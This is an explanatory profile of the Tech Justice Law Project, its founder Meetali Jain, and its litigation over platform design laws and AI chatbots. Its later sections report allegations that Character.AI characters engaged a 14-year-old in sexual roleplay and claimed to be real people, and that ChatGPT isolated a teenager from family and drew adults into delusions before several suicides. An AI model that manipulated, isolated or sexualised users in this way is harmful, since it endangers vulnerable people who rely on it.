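# The Tech Justice Law Project: its founding, its mission and the background of Meetali Jain

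## Who is Meetali Jain, and how did a human rights lawyer come to work on technology?

The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) is a small US nonprofit that tries to hold technology companies to account through the courts. Meetali Jain, a human rights lawyer, founded it in 2023 and still directs it. Since 2026 it has used the name Tech Justice Law.

Jain came to technology late in her career. "I kind of accidentally became a tech reform advocate and litigator," she said in *EVAP Ep 50 Meetali Jain* (2025), an episode of the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's podcast on preventing mass atrocities. Most accounts of her earlier career repeat the official biography on Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team* page, sometimes almost word for word, as a University of Mississippi speaker page (2025) does. Court dockets and conference programmes confirm much of that biography but complicate one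 part of it.

### Detainees, law firms and law schools

The official biography begins after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with Jain representing people accused of terrorism, including prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, the US naval base in Cuba. Outside sources document this better than the rest of Jain's early work. A February order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Gherebi v. Obama* (2009) lists Jain among the lawyers for Falen Gherebi, a Guantanamo prisoner who was seeking a writ of habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court makes the government justify a detention or end it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In Re* case history, the Supreme Court had ruled the year before, in *Boumediene v. Bush*, that the prisoners had a right to a prompt habeas hearing. The order lists Jain next to Richard J. Wilson, under the International Human Rights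 Law Clinic at American University in Washington. (In a law clinic, students work on real cases under their teachers.) The team also included the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky and lawyers from the Center for Constitutional Rights. The court's opinion of April 2009 lists Jain again.

According to a conference biography from the Global Alliance for Justice Education (GAJE), Jain practiced law for six years before entering academia. The Guantanamo case that the court record confirms therefore dates from her teaching years, not the start of her career. She may well have represented detainees earlier too, since nothing in the record rules it out.

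The main source for Jain's organising in South Asian and Muslim communities is her own account, since such work leaves no court record. In the podcast interview she called it "very personal", because she is of South Asian origin and the government was targeting elders in communities she belonged to. She also linked that period to her present work. The government did the surveillance then. Over the next two decades, by her account, it outsourced much of it to the largest technology companies or carried it out with them, so a lawyer concerned about surveillance now has to watch both.

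Jain practised at two firms, Morrison & Foerster and Goldstein Demchak. Only her official biography mentions the Morrison & Foerster job. The Goldstein Demchak job has independent support from *Meetali Jain (Oakland, CA)*, a page in the database of the legal news service Law360. The page connects her to *McClain v. Lufkin Industries*, a job discrimination case that began in a Texas federal court in 1997, though she may have joined it much later. It also connects her to a December 2024 suit against Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, but still lists her at Goldstein Demchak, apparently because Law360 never updated her firm.

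She also clerked for judges Virginia Phillips, of the federal trial court for central California, and Yvonne Mokgoro, of South Africa's Constitutional Court, helping them with research and drafting. A later GAJE biography confirms both clerkships. Jain taught at Seton Hall Law School in New Jersey as well as at American University, and then spent years in South Africa. She lectured at the University of Cape Town, where she also directed the Constitutional Literacy and Service Initiative, which sends law students into high schools to teach the constitution. She later became a senior researcher at the Centre for Applied Legal Studies, working on gender and on business and human rights, which concerns what companies owe to the people their operations affect.

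Much of business and human rights, the subject most relevant to her later work, consists of "soft law", principles that companies endorse but courts cannot enforce. Jain told the Global Centre's podcast that she has a love-hate relationship with international human rights work for this reason. She finds it forward-thinking, but she thinks only enforceable law gives anyone much leverage against such large companies. She also took a more hopeful impression from South Africa, where she saw an ambitious constitution and regulators who could still do their jobs, and she expects some of the most interesting rulings against technology companies to come from courts outside the United States and Europe.

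### Avaaz, Facebook and Assam

Jain dates her interest in technology to the 2016 US presidential election and the alarm about online disinformation that followed it. In 2017 she was Campaign and Legal Director at Avaaz, a mainly online campaign group that Ricken Patel had founded ten years earlier. The Hindu put its membership at 44 million. There, her interest soon moved beyond American elections to countries where hate speech on social media preceded street violence. The most prominent example was Myanmar, where state-led violence drove out some 700,000 Rohingya Muslims in 2017. A UN report the next year called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective".

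Avaaz thought it saw something similar in Assam, a state in north-eastern India. On 31 August 2019 the Indian government published a register of Assam's citizens that left out nearly two million residents. According to The Daily Star's *Facebook a 'megaphone for hate'*, people had to prove that their families had lived in India before 24 March 1971, when large numbers began fleeing the conflict in what is now Bangladesh. Most of those left out were Muslims, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Failed The Rohingya In Myanmar*, and they risked becoming stateless.

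On 28 October 2019 Avaaz published a study of what people had been posting about them on Facebook. It had used Assamese keywords to collect about 800 posts and comments about Assam and the register, and compared them with the three tiers of hate speech in Facebook's rules, as described in ITPro's *Facebook’s 'reliance on AI' leaves minority groups vulnerable to hate speech*. Avaaz judged that 213 of them, about 26.5%, broke those rules. Posts and comments calling Bengali Muslims "pigs", "dogs", "rapists" or "terrorists" had drawn about 100,000 shares and at least 5.4 million views. Avaaz reported all 213 to Facebook, which had removed 96 of them (45%) by September.

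The 26.5% doesn't estimate how much hate speech Assamese users saw on Facebook, because it comes from a keyword search that targeted such posts. Avaaz also stressed that native speakers had found the posts easily and that Facebook had detected none of them beforehand. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people searching the site can't find posts that Facebook has already deleted. The removal count is stronger evidence, because it covers posts that someone had brought to Facebook's attention.

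Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it removes content that breaks its rules "as soon as we become aware of it", and that some of what Avaaz had flagged did not break them. In ThePrint's *Like with Rohingyas, Facebook aiding hate speech against Bengali Muslims in Assam*, a spokesperson responded to the charge that Facebook relied on software where it needed people by saying that it had native-speaking reviewers for nine languages used in India, including Assamese. Facebook did not say how many reviewers it had when VICE News covered the story in *Facebook has become a megaphone for hate against Muslims in India*. Avaaz said it had asked for a dedicated team that knew Assam's history and divisions, and that Facebook had declined. Some of the 117 posts that stayed up may have been borderline, but Facebook could have easily answered the complaint about staffing if it had enough Assamese reviewers,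 and it did not.

Relations between the campaigners and Facebook were poor by then. In July 2019 Alaphia Zoyab, a senior campaigner at Avaaz, held a video call with Facebook's India staff about 180 posts from across the country. Zoyab told *TIME* that the most senior Facebook official on the call walked out halfway through, saying he had other important things to do. The Wire repeated her account.

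In the podcast interview, six years later, Jain recalled taking the Assam findings to Facebook's leadership and its human rights team, where they "fell on deaf ears". The most Facebook offered the campaigners was to become a "trusted partner" and work with it on content moderation. Jain thought this "kind of ridiculous", because one of the best-resourced companies in the world was asking a very small team at a nonprofit to help police its site. She concluded that negotiating with these companies is "a fool's errand". Only her side of this is public, and a company could fairly answer that it ought to consult outside experts.

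She also took a practical lesson from it. The team kept documenting hate speech in India and elsewhere and sending Facebook spreadsheets of posts, and Facebook would take down "maybe" a third. (The published figure for Assam is higher, at 45%, but Jain was speaking from memory about several countries.) More posts then appeared, and the team had to start again. Jain compares this to Whack-a-Mole and now urges advocates to target a product's design, such as the algorithm that decides which posts spread, instead of individual posts. Her advice seems sound even if Facebook's reviewers were better than Avaaz thought, because if Facebook had removed every reported post, a few campaigners would still have had to find them.

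There is no record of how much of the research or writing Jain did for the Assam report, so it would be wrong to call it her study. BuzzFeed News, ThePrint and The Daily Star all quote Zoyab and do not mention Jain, and Zoyab spoke for Avaaz on the July call. Jain's post at Avaaz is on record, as is her later account of the dealings with Facebook. In the interview she says "we" throughout and refers to Avaaz only as "a different nonprofit", but the place, the dates and her job title are enough to identify it.

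In 2021 Jain moved to Reset Tech, a group that works on the threats digital platforms pose to democracy. According to her official biography, she worked mainly on technology law and policy in the United States. When Jain describes her policy years, she talks mostly about how frustrated she was by the end, after seeing the industry's lobbyists defeat one bill after another.

### The law she was turning to

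Technology companies sued in the United States have two defences that they raise early. Computer Says Maybe, a podcast that devoted an episode to Jain's work, describes them as the routine way to get a case thrown out before trial. Companies usually raise them in a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the claims fail in law even if every alleged fact is true. A company that wins such a motion will usually never have to show the other side its internal documents or face a jury.

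Section 230, part of a law that Congress passed in 1996, is the better known of the two. It bars claims that treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of content that somebody else provided (quoted in Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision*). If a man libels his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the man but not Facebook. It is harder to tell whether a company is still only publishing another person's words, or doing something of its own, when its software recommends a video to someone who never searched for it.

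The Supreme Court took up that question in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, but declined to answer it in May 2023. This left the lower courts' protection for recommendations in place. *The Changing Landscape of AI Regulation in the United States* (2025), a law review article, criticizes the ruling because it "kicks the can down the road". The industry had argued hard for the protection. Newstead (2023), chief legal officer of Facebook's owner, Meta, argued in *Defending Our Ability to Protect and Empower People on Our Apps* that without Section 230, companies could not sort and filter content in ways that keep terrorist material away from users. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Gonzalez v. Google Amicus Brief* (2023) also warned that an exception for recommendations would in effect undo the whole statute. That concern has force because software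 ranks nearly everything a person sees on a large site. The opposing view is that Congress meant to protect companies when they carry other people's speech, and that companies are responsible for the harmful features they design.

The First Amendment to the Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and a court that orders someone to pay damages for speech is part of the government. A company can therefore argue in its defence that a lawsuit would punish protected expression, whether its users' or its own. This defence matters most where Section 230 does not clearly apply, as may be the case with a chatbot, whose words come from the company's software and not from another user. In the Character.AI case that later made TJLP known, the defendants argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit on that ground. New India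 Abroad's *Meetali Jain leads landmark case against Google AI firm after teens death* reported that she wrote that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind such chatbots) are speech. Her ruling let the case go forward but did not bind other courts.

Jain's preference for targeting design rather than content, which she learned from spreadsheets of hate speech, is therefore also useful in court, because a claim that a company built a dangerous product is more likely to get past both defences than a claim that it hosted dangerous words. She also reads comments by Supreme Court justices as a hint that, on the right facts, they might not give algorithmic amplification full First Amendment protection.

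An organisation can press such arguments in two ways. One is to support a case that someone else has brought, most often with an amicus ("friend of the court") brief, a written argument from a person or group that is not a party. Meta and the NYU center both took part in *Gonzalez* this way. TJLP has done so on the other side, in an appeal over Meta's attempt to have a large group of cases dismissed under Section 230. It joined the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Common Sense Media and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy, which describes the work in *C4D partners with legal and social media experts on amicus brief*. The researchers explained how particular design features work and how Meta could build them differently without touching what users post. Judges may find such a brief useful or ignore it, and those who file one cannot demand documents, question witnesses or agree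 a settlement.

In direct litigation, a lawyer represents a client who sues, and has all those powers along with the costs and duties. The lawyer has to draft the claims, survive the motion to dismiss, find the evidence and put the client's interests first, even if that means a quiet settlement when a public ruling would better serve the cause. A few people can write amicus briefs in several cases at once, but taking even one lawsuit to trial can take years. Jain planned for TJLP to do the lighter work, but about a year later she took on direct litigation when a mother named Megan Garcia came to her looking for a lawyer.

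## Why was the project founded in 2023, and what was it meant to do?

Jain founded TJLP because she had come to think that American courts, more than legislatures, decide what technology companies can get away with. In the interview with the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, she said that the industry's lobbyists defeat almost every bill to restrain it in Congress and the state legislatures. When a bill does become law, the industry immediately sues to strike it down as unconstitutional. In her experience, this happens whoever is president. She concluded that accountability depends on judges, and that reformers needed people whose main job was to work on the courts.

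The part about lawsuits is well supported. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has brought many of them. In September 2022, California enacted its Age-Appropriate Design Code, which governs how online services treat children. According to the timeline in Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, CITP, and 11 Design Scholars and Practitioners File Amicus Brief* (2025), NetChoice sued three months later, a year and a half before the law was due to take effect, and a federal judge blocked all of it in September 2023. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) credits the group with successful challenges to age-verification laws "around the country". In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), Judge Milan Smith, writing for the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers California), lists seven rulings from 2024 and 2025 in which trial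 judges applied the strictest First Amendment test to social media laws from six states, and NetChoice is the named plaintiff in five of them.

Jain's claim about lobbying is harder to accept as she states it. She gives no count of bills, and NetChoice's lawsuits challenge bills that did pass. California's legislature passed the Design Code unanimously. Her description probably fits Congress better than the states, since Congress still has not passed a general data privacy law.

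NetChoice has also begun to lose on appeal. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, reports that the Ninth Circuit largely rejected NetChoice's challenges to two California laws within a year. (Johnson filed a brief supporting California in one of the cases.) In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a case over its social media law, a decision that Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, attribute to "moral panic". These defeats weaken the idea that courts will strike down any law the industry dislikes, but they support Jain's decision to concentrate on the courts, since it was evidently possible to win there.

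### A plan to help other people's cases

TJLP began as a project of Campaign for Accountability, a Washington watchdog charity. According to a 2025 advertisement for a law fellow, it was founded to strengthen lawsuits against technology companies and to "reimagine the legal doctrine and discourse" that governs them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Job Description*, an undated advertisement for a student placement, divides this work into four areas.

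TJLP's most ambitious aim was for legal scholars to rethink basic concepts such as free speech and corporate accountability, and to produce work that would influence judges and lawmakers. The advertisement cites the law professor Mary Anne Franks, who argues that treating speech as superior to all other rights has helped to produce a deregulated internet. TJLP also planned to build a network of litigators and supply them with research, amicus briefs and introductions to possible clients. It would create shared resources: directories of lawyers, trackers of cases and bills, vetted model legislation and training for state attorneys general. It would also recruit students and young lawyers into the field and encourage them to ask "what the law should be" as well as what it is.

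TJLP planned to introduce people with claims to litigators "willing and able to file" rather than represent them itself. Jain told the Global Centre that "we didn't plan to directly litigate ourselves so soon", which suggests that she expected TJLP to do so eventually.

In its fellowship advertisement for 2025 graduates, the Tech Justice Law Project calls itself the "connective tissue" between lawsuits and the tech reform movement. In practice this meant finding engineers, academics or campaigners with knowledge useful to a case, getting that knowledge before the judge, and explaining the case to reporters and the wider movement. The project justifies the publicity by arguing that judges are no more insulated from public opinion than lawmakers are, so the stories of people harmed by technology matter as much as the legal issues.

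In December 2023, within its first year, TJLP supported more than 60 experts and advocacy groups in filing briefs to defend the Design Code on appeal, according to Accountable Tech's *Broad Group of Advocates and Experts File Amicus Briefs* (2023). By early 2025, it was also publishing a monthly round-up of technology cases with the news site Tech Policy Press, as Tech Justice Law's list of updates shows.

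### Dark patterns and the Design Code

The Ninth Circuit sent most of the Design Code case back to the trial judge, Beth Labson Freeman, in August 2024. NetChoice asked her to block the law again, and that December Jain and her colleague Melodi Dinçer, together with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, filed an amicus brief for a dozen researchers and practitioners. Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Design Researchers and Practitioners as Amici Curiae* (2024) deals with one provision, the ban on "dark patterns", interface features that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The Code forbids companies to use them to get children to hand over unnecessary personal information, give up privacy protections, or do anything the company has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to their health or well-being.

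NetChoice had focused on features such as autoplay and continuous scroll, which affect how people see content. TJLP answered with examples of designs that have little to do with speech. The Federal Trade Commission had accused Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, of arranging its buttons so confusingly that players could run up charges with a single press, and Epic settled for $245 million. Amazon paid $70 million over a system that let children spend real money inside games. Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed, which allegedly encouraged reckless driving. TJLP compared rules against such designs to rules about the paint on children's toys.

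These examples mattered because NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its uses. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had made such challenges much harder. The challenger must establish everything the law covers, then show that the unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the legitimate ones. Every *Fortnite* button therefore counted against NetChoice, as a legitimate use of the law. TJLP argued that if a judge did find some effect on speech, she should apply intermediate scrutiny, a more forgiving test for laws that apply regardless of what anyone is saying. Under that test, the state has to show that the law serves an important interest and burdens speech no more than that interest requires.

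Freeman blocked the whole law again in March 2025. She agreed with TJLP's conclusion that NetChoice was unlikely to succeed in its facial First Amendment challenge to the dark patterns ban. But she found the ban too vague, a separate constitutional objection that TJLP had not addressed in its brief. TJLP responded to that objection in its second brief, on appeal that June, arguing that companies know which designs hurt children because they build them that way.

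The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded. In March 2026 Smith wrote that the state's examples, such as using a child's data to put an abuser in touch with the child, were extreme. The law gave companies no way to know whether "materially detrimental" also covered lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. The court kept the ban blocked, along with restrictions on the use of children's data, but lifted the block on the law as a whole.

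Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what this freed California to enforce, including high-privacy default settings for children and a duty to either estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The case then went back to Freeman. Holland & Knight (2026), another firm, cautioned that the law might still go unenforced for some time, because the state had once before agreed to wait when NetChoice renewed its challenge. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* points out that the legislature could fix the dark patterns ban by deleting the vague words, and that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not contain them.

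### Addictive feeds

California's other law, SB 976, is narrower. It bars social media companies from giving minors an "addictive feed", one built from records of their past behaviour, unless a parent consents. The state enacted it in September 2024, and NetChoice sued in November. On 31 December, Judge Edward Davila rejected NetChoice's First Amendment argument about feeds, and NetChoice appealed.

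In March 2025, TJLP joined the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 18 scholars and practitioners in a brief to the Ninth Circuit. EPIC's lawyers signed it, so TJLP's part was closer to the coalition work it had originally planned. EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Tech Justice Law Project* (2025) starts from a question the Supreme Court left open in *Moody*. The Court had indicated that a company expresses itself when it enforces content rules, for instance by removing pro-Nazi posts, but had not decided whether the same is true of algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online".

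The brief argues that a personalised feed carries no message from the company, because of how it works. The company records what each user likes, clicks and lingers on. A machine-learning system, set to increase use of the site, finds the combination of those signals that best predicts use. It then compares each user with others who behave similarly and shows them what held those people's attention. It never assesses the content of a post. It may even promote posts that break the company's own rules, which would be odd if the feed were the company's editorial voice. NetChoice had argued that the feed does carry a message, that this is the best mix of content for the user. The brief replies that, by this reasoning, a tailor could claim First Amendment protection for a suit because it carries the message "this is the best fit for you".

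In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left the feed restrictions in place without adopting this theory. According to Smith's later opinion, the court held that NetChoice had not developed the factual record a facial challenge needs, and that the First Amendment question "will surely vary from platform to platform". Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own suits, as EPIC (2026) reported.

Those suits went to Davila, who refused on 5 August 2026 to block the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, quotes him as calling a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He reasoned that a site recommends cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, not because its board likes cats. This is very close to the brief's argument, but TJLP probably doesn't deserve credit for it, since Davila had already ruled the same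 way before TJLP signed anything. EPIC (2025) says his first ruling drew heavily on a brief that EPIC had filed in his court. The companies' case was before the Ninth Circuit in September 2026, so the appeal court may now have to answer the question it avoided.

### Does regulating design restrict speech?

The most serious objection to SB 976 is that it violates teenagers' own right to receive speech. Mackey (2026) makes this argument in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The law requires young people to get a parent's permission before a site may recommend other users' posts to them. Even if EPIC and TJLP are right that the algorithm expresses nothing, a sixteen-year-old may never see a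 stranger's video that her feed would have shown her, because she doesn't know to search for it.

There is also a dispute about whether design and content can be separated. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported NetChoice in the Design Code case, called data collection and the selection of content "inextricably intertwined", according to CITP's *New Developments in California’s Age-Appropriate Design Code Litigation*. The center predicted that sites unable to tailor content would start charging or shut minors out. But EPIC and TJLP say a company could stop using behavioural data in its feeds and keep all its content rules.

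Critics can point to one clear case of a "design" law that applied to content. ACLU (2024) called the Design Code a content-based regulation of speech presented as a privacy law. Later that year the Ninth Circuit found that one of the law's central requirements probably violated the First Amendment. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, which NetChoice said would turn them into "roving censors". That phrase is loaded, but a company can't reduce the risk without deciding which material is harmful.

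TJLP replies that the laws it defends remove nothing from the internet. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, EPIC, and 18 Law & Technology Scholars File Amicus Brief* (2025), Dinçer says that SB 976 lets companies personalise young users' feeds "based on what they actually want to see", meaning their stated preferences instead of guesses drawn from surveillance. A teenager can still follow accounts, search, and ask for more on a subject.

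This seems a better defence than claiming that feeds are not speech, because it answers the teenager's objection directly. She loses one way of finding things but keeps several others. Whether that is enough depends on how much young people find through recommendations, which has to be settled by evidence. The reply is strongest for features like the *Fortnite* button, where there is no speech to lose. It also works better when a law names a technique, as SB 976 does, than when it names a harm and leaves companies to work out which designs cause it.

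Jain would like the law to be more open-ended. In the Global Centre interview, she favoured giving technology companies duties of care and loyalty towards the people who use their products, comparable to what a doctor owes a patient. She likes this approach because nobody would have to list every possible harm in advance. She thought the chance of legislators adopting such a duty was "slim", and acknowledged that some litigators consider it redundant, or even weaker than the duties companies already owe consumers. The Design Code ruling suggests another difficulty, because the dark patterns ban failed because of its open-ended wording. A duty that courts develop case by case, after an injury, may be less open to that objection than a statute that requires companies to predict what will harm children in general.

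Jain prefers enforceable law to voluntary norms because of her years of dealing with Facebook. She complained that after the violence in Myanmar its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "got away with just saying, I'm sorry". She doesn't think a statute is enough on its own either, and calls Europe's data protection law, which she considers the strongest in the world, "woefully under enforced".

### How the mission changed

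In 2025 Tech Justice Law Project's home page, *Protecting Our Rights in a Digital Age*, still described the organisation as working with "a collective of legal experts, policy advocates, digital rights organizations, and technologists" to make legal and policy frameworks "fit for the digital age". It listed the same four activities as the original plan. The page described TJLP as helping others to collaborate on lawsuits, although by then TJLP had clients of its own.

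By November 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Donate* page listed its methods as "impact litigation, policy advocacy, and public education", with the aim of challenging technology companies that abuse their power and defending people hurt by new technologies. Impact litigation means lawsuits chosen to change law or industry practice as well as to help the client. It now came first in the list, and according to the page, donations would go towards "bringing cases". The description no longer mentioned the collective, and it identified opponents and people to defend instead of using neutral language about frameworks.

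The project's focus has also shifted. The older text referred to "online spaces", which mostly suggests social media. Tech Justice Law Project's *Our Issue Areas* now lists AI safety, AI monetisation and scams, digital likeness, human rights and freedom of thought. Parts of the 2023 plan remain under other headings. The website still carries the litigation tracker and monthly round-ups, and TJLP counts its reports for litigators and enforcers as public education.

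## How did it come to focus on AI chatbots?

TJLP's first chatbot case began when Megan Garcia, who lives in Florida, called Jain about a year after the project was founded. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, and she believed he had been sexually groomed online. Character.AI is a companion chatbot service where users have personal and often emotional conversations with software that plays a character or a friend.

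Jain told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that after hanging up she had to look up what Character.AI was. The last chatbots she remembered were scripted customer-service bots. She started contacting organisations and found a youth organisation already working on the problem because its members' peers were using the service. TJLP has worked with it since. In *TIME*'s profile of her (2026), Jain says she had known it was "a matter of time" before a generative AI product harmed children. Both accounts can be true, but the first explains more about TJLP, which evidently had no plan for chatbot cases until a client brought one.

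Other lawyers had already turned down the case. Jain is guessing at their reasons, but she believes they assumed the company would get it dismissed. They would have had grounds for that assumption. The companies' later motion to dismiss, quoted by the think tank AEI, relied on a long line of cases in which courts threw out claims that blamed media and technology companies for a suicide or a killing.

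### A chatbot as a defective product

TJLP filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in October 2024 in the federal trial court in Orlando. Its co-counsel was the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that opened in 2021 to bring cases over social media's effects on young people. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. (She also named Google's parent company, Alphabet, but dropped it the following April.)

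Her allegations appear in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway's order on the motions to dismiss in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Conway had to treat the allegations as true at that stage. Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and up. He talked mostly with characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, sometimes in sexual terms, and within a couple of months he was addicted. He spent more time alone and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and attributed his troubles to social media. He sent his last messages to one of the characters, moments before his death.

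Garcia's case against Google rested on the app's origins. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a language model at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start their own company. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 signed a $2.7 billion licensing deal with it and rehired both men. Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped to put it on the market.

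Garcia also sued for negligence and deceptive trade practices, but the product liability claim was unusual. In such a claim, the plaintiff argues that a product caused harm because its maker designed it defectively or sold it without adequate warning. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the maker knew of the defect. The claim also focuses on what a company built rather than what a chatbot said, the approach Jain had come to prefer after her years with Facebook. Garcia complained that Character.AI did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or block indecent content, and programmed its characters to act human, including a display that imitated someone typing.

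### What Conway decided

Conway issued her order on 21 May 2025. To decide whether Character.AI was a product, she started from the general rule, which favoured the companies, that words, ideas and images are not products. Courts have therefore refused to apply strict liability to the content of video games or *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But they sometimes treat the medium that delivers such content as a product. A Florida trial court had done so with the Lyft app in a lawsuit over a crash, because the plaintiff claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway likewise ruled that Garcia could treat Character.AI as a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas expressed in it. She reasoned that even if the conversations did the harm, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

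The companies mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the entire suit because the characters' output is speech that users have a right to receive. Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage". The companies had compared the characters to figures in video games and to people on social media without explaining how they were alike. Conway thought the question was whether the output expresses anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

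The ruling was narrower than some coverage suggested. Courthouse News reported that Conway said the company's language models "are not speech", but she only declined to rule that they are, and the companies could have raised the point again later. She also made no finding about what caused Sewell's death and did not mention Section 230 in the order. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell rather than his mother. The founders could renew their objection to the court's jurisdiction over them after 90 days. The remaining claims, including those against Google, went forward.

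Character.AI responded that it cares "deeply about the safety of our users", according to the Free Speech Center. The developers' lawyers had warned that a ruling against them on speech could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Free-speech advocates attacked the ruling within weeks. The campaign group FIRE, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory". It offered the court a brief supporting an immediate appeal, *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which stressed how much people now rely on AI to communicate and find information. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) considered it unfortunate that a judge could doubt that it is. The law professor Eric Goldman, on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, took the words "at this stage" as a sign that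 Conway was uncomfortable ruling in a new area of law.

There is a good argument behind these complaints, and Conway's own order contains some of the material for it. She cites Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers. If listeners have their own rights, it is not obvious why it should matter whether a person or a program wrote the sentence they want to read. Barrett was also asking about software that removes posts, and software that writes dialogue seems closer to speech.

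The alleged defects are also harder to separate from the characters' words than the product theory implies. Garcia objected that the characters stammered, said "Uhm" and insisted they were real people, all of which is dialogue. A court order requiring the company to remove it would change what the characters say, and the companies argued that such an order would violate their users' right to receive speech.

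TJLP's reply is partly about whose rights are at stake. In *Protecting Our Freedom to Think*, the group says it resists the industry's attempt to "assign First Amendment rights to AI products", and that manipulation by companies can itself undermine people's ability to form their own opinions. Garcia's lawyers also told Conway that the companies were taking an "all or nothing" approach, since an app can be a service in some respects and a product in others. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, they argued that the company could have programmed the app to avoid abusing children, and that its small warning that the characters make everything up was ineffective.

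The point about AI products having rights doesn't fully answer the objection, because the companies were relying on their users' rights, not the chatbot's. Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights. The argument about design is stronger. A company can check a user's age or add a button for reporting problems without changing any conversation, so a plaintiff might win a claim over the lack of these features even if everything a chatbot produces is protected speech. But she would then have to persuade a jury that the missing age check, and not just the conversation, led to the death.

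No higher court considered any of this in Garcia's case. FIRE explains that a company that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually has to wait until the case ends in a judgment before it can appeal. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026 for an undisclosed sum, which ended the case and left them nothing to appeal. Conway's order therefore remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and Garcia's allegations never went to trial.

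### From one case to many

TJLP took on a second companion chatbot, Replika, before Conway had ruled. Tech Justice Law reported that in late January 2025 it joined Young People's Alliance and Encode in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. They accused the app of deceptive practices and asked for an investigation. This was closer to TJLP's original plan of supporting enforcement by others, since the agency would have had to bring any case itself.

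The Garcia suit brought what *TIME* describes as a flood of calls about other harms from chatbots. In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center said that by November 2025 they had together taken on five more families with cases against Character.AI, its founders and Google. They also said they represented several more families who had not yet sued.

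Matthew and Maria Raine were among the people who contacted TJLP. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in spring 2025. He had been using ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general-purpose assistant, not as a companion. The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, with TJLP and the law firm Edelson PC as counsel. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from the people he loved. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they use a standard test from strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

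OpenAI has expressed sympathy for the family and said that protecting minors is a priority, but it denies liability for Adam's death, and no court has decided whether it is liable.

The move to ChatGPT greatly widened the scope of TJLP's work and extended it to adults. Character.AI's app had been downloaded more than ten million times by late 2024, while OpenAI claimed over 700 million weekly ChatGPT users by August 2025. On 6 November 2025, TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco, on behalf of six adults and one teenager (Fortune, 2025). Four of them had died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. According to Tech Justice Law, the consequences for the survivors included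 involuntary commitment to hospital, damaged professional reputations and debt.

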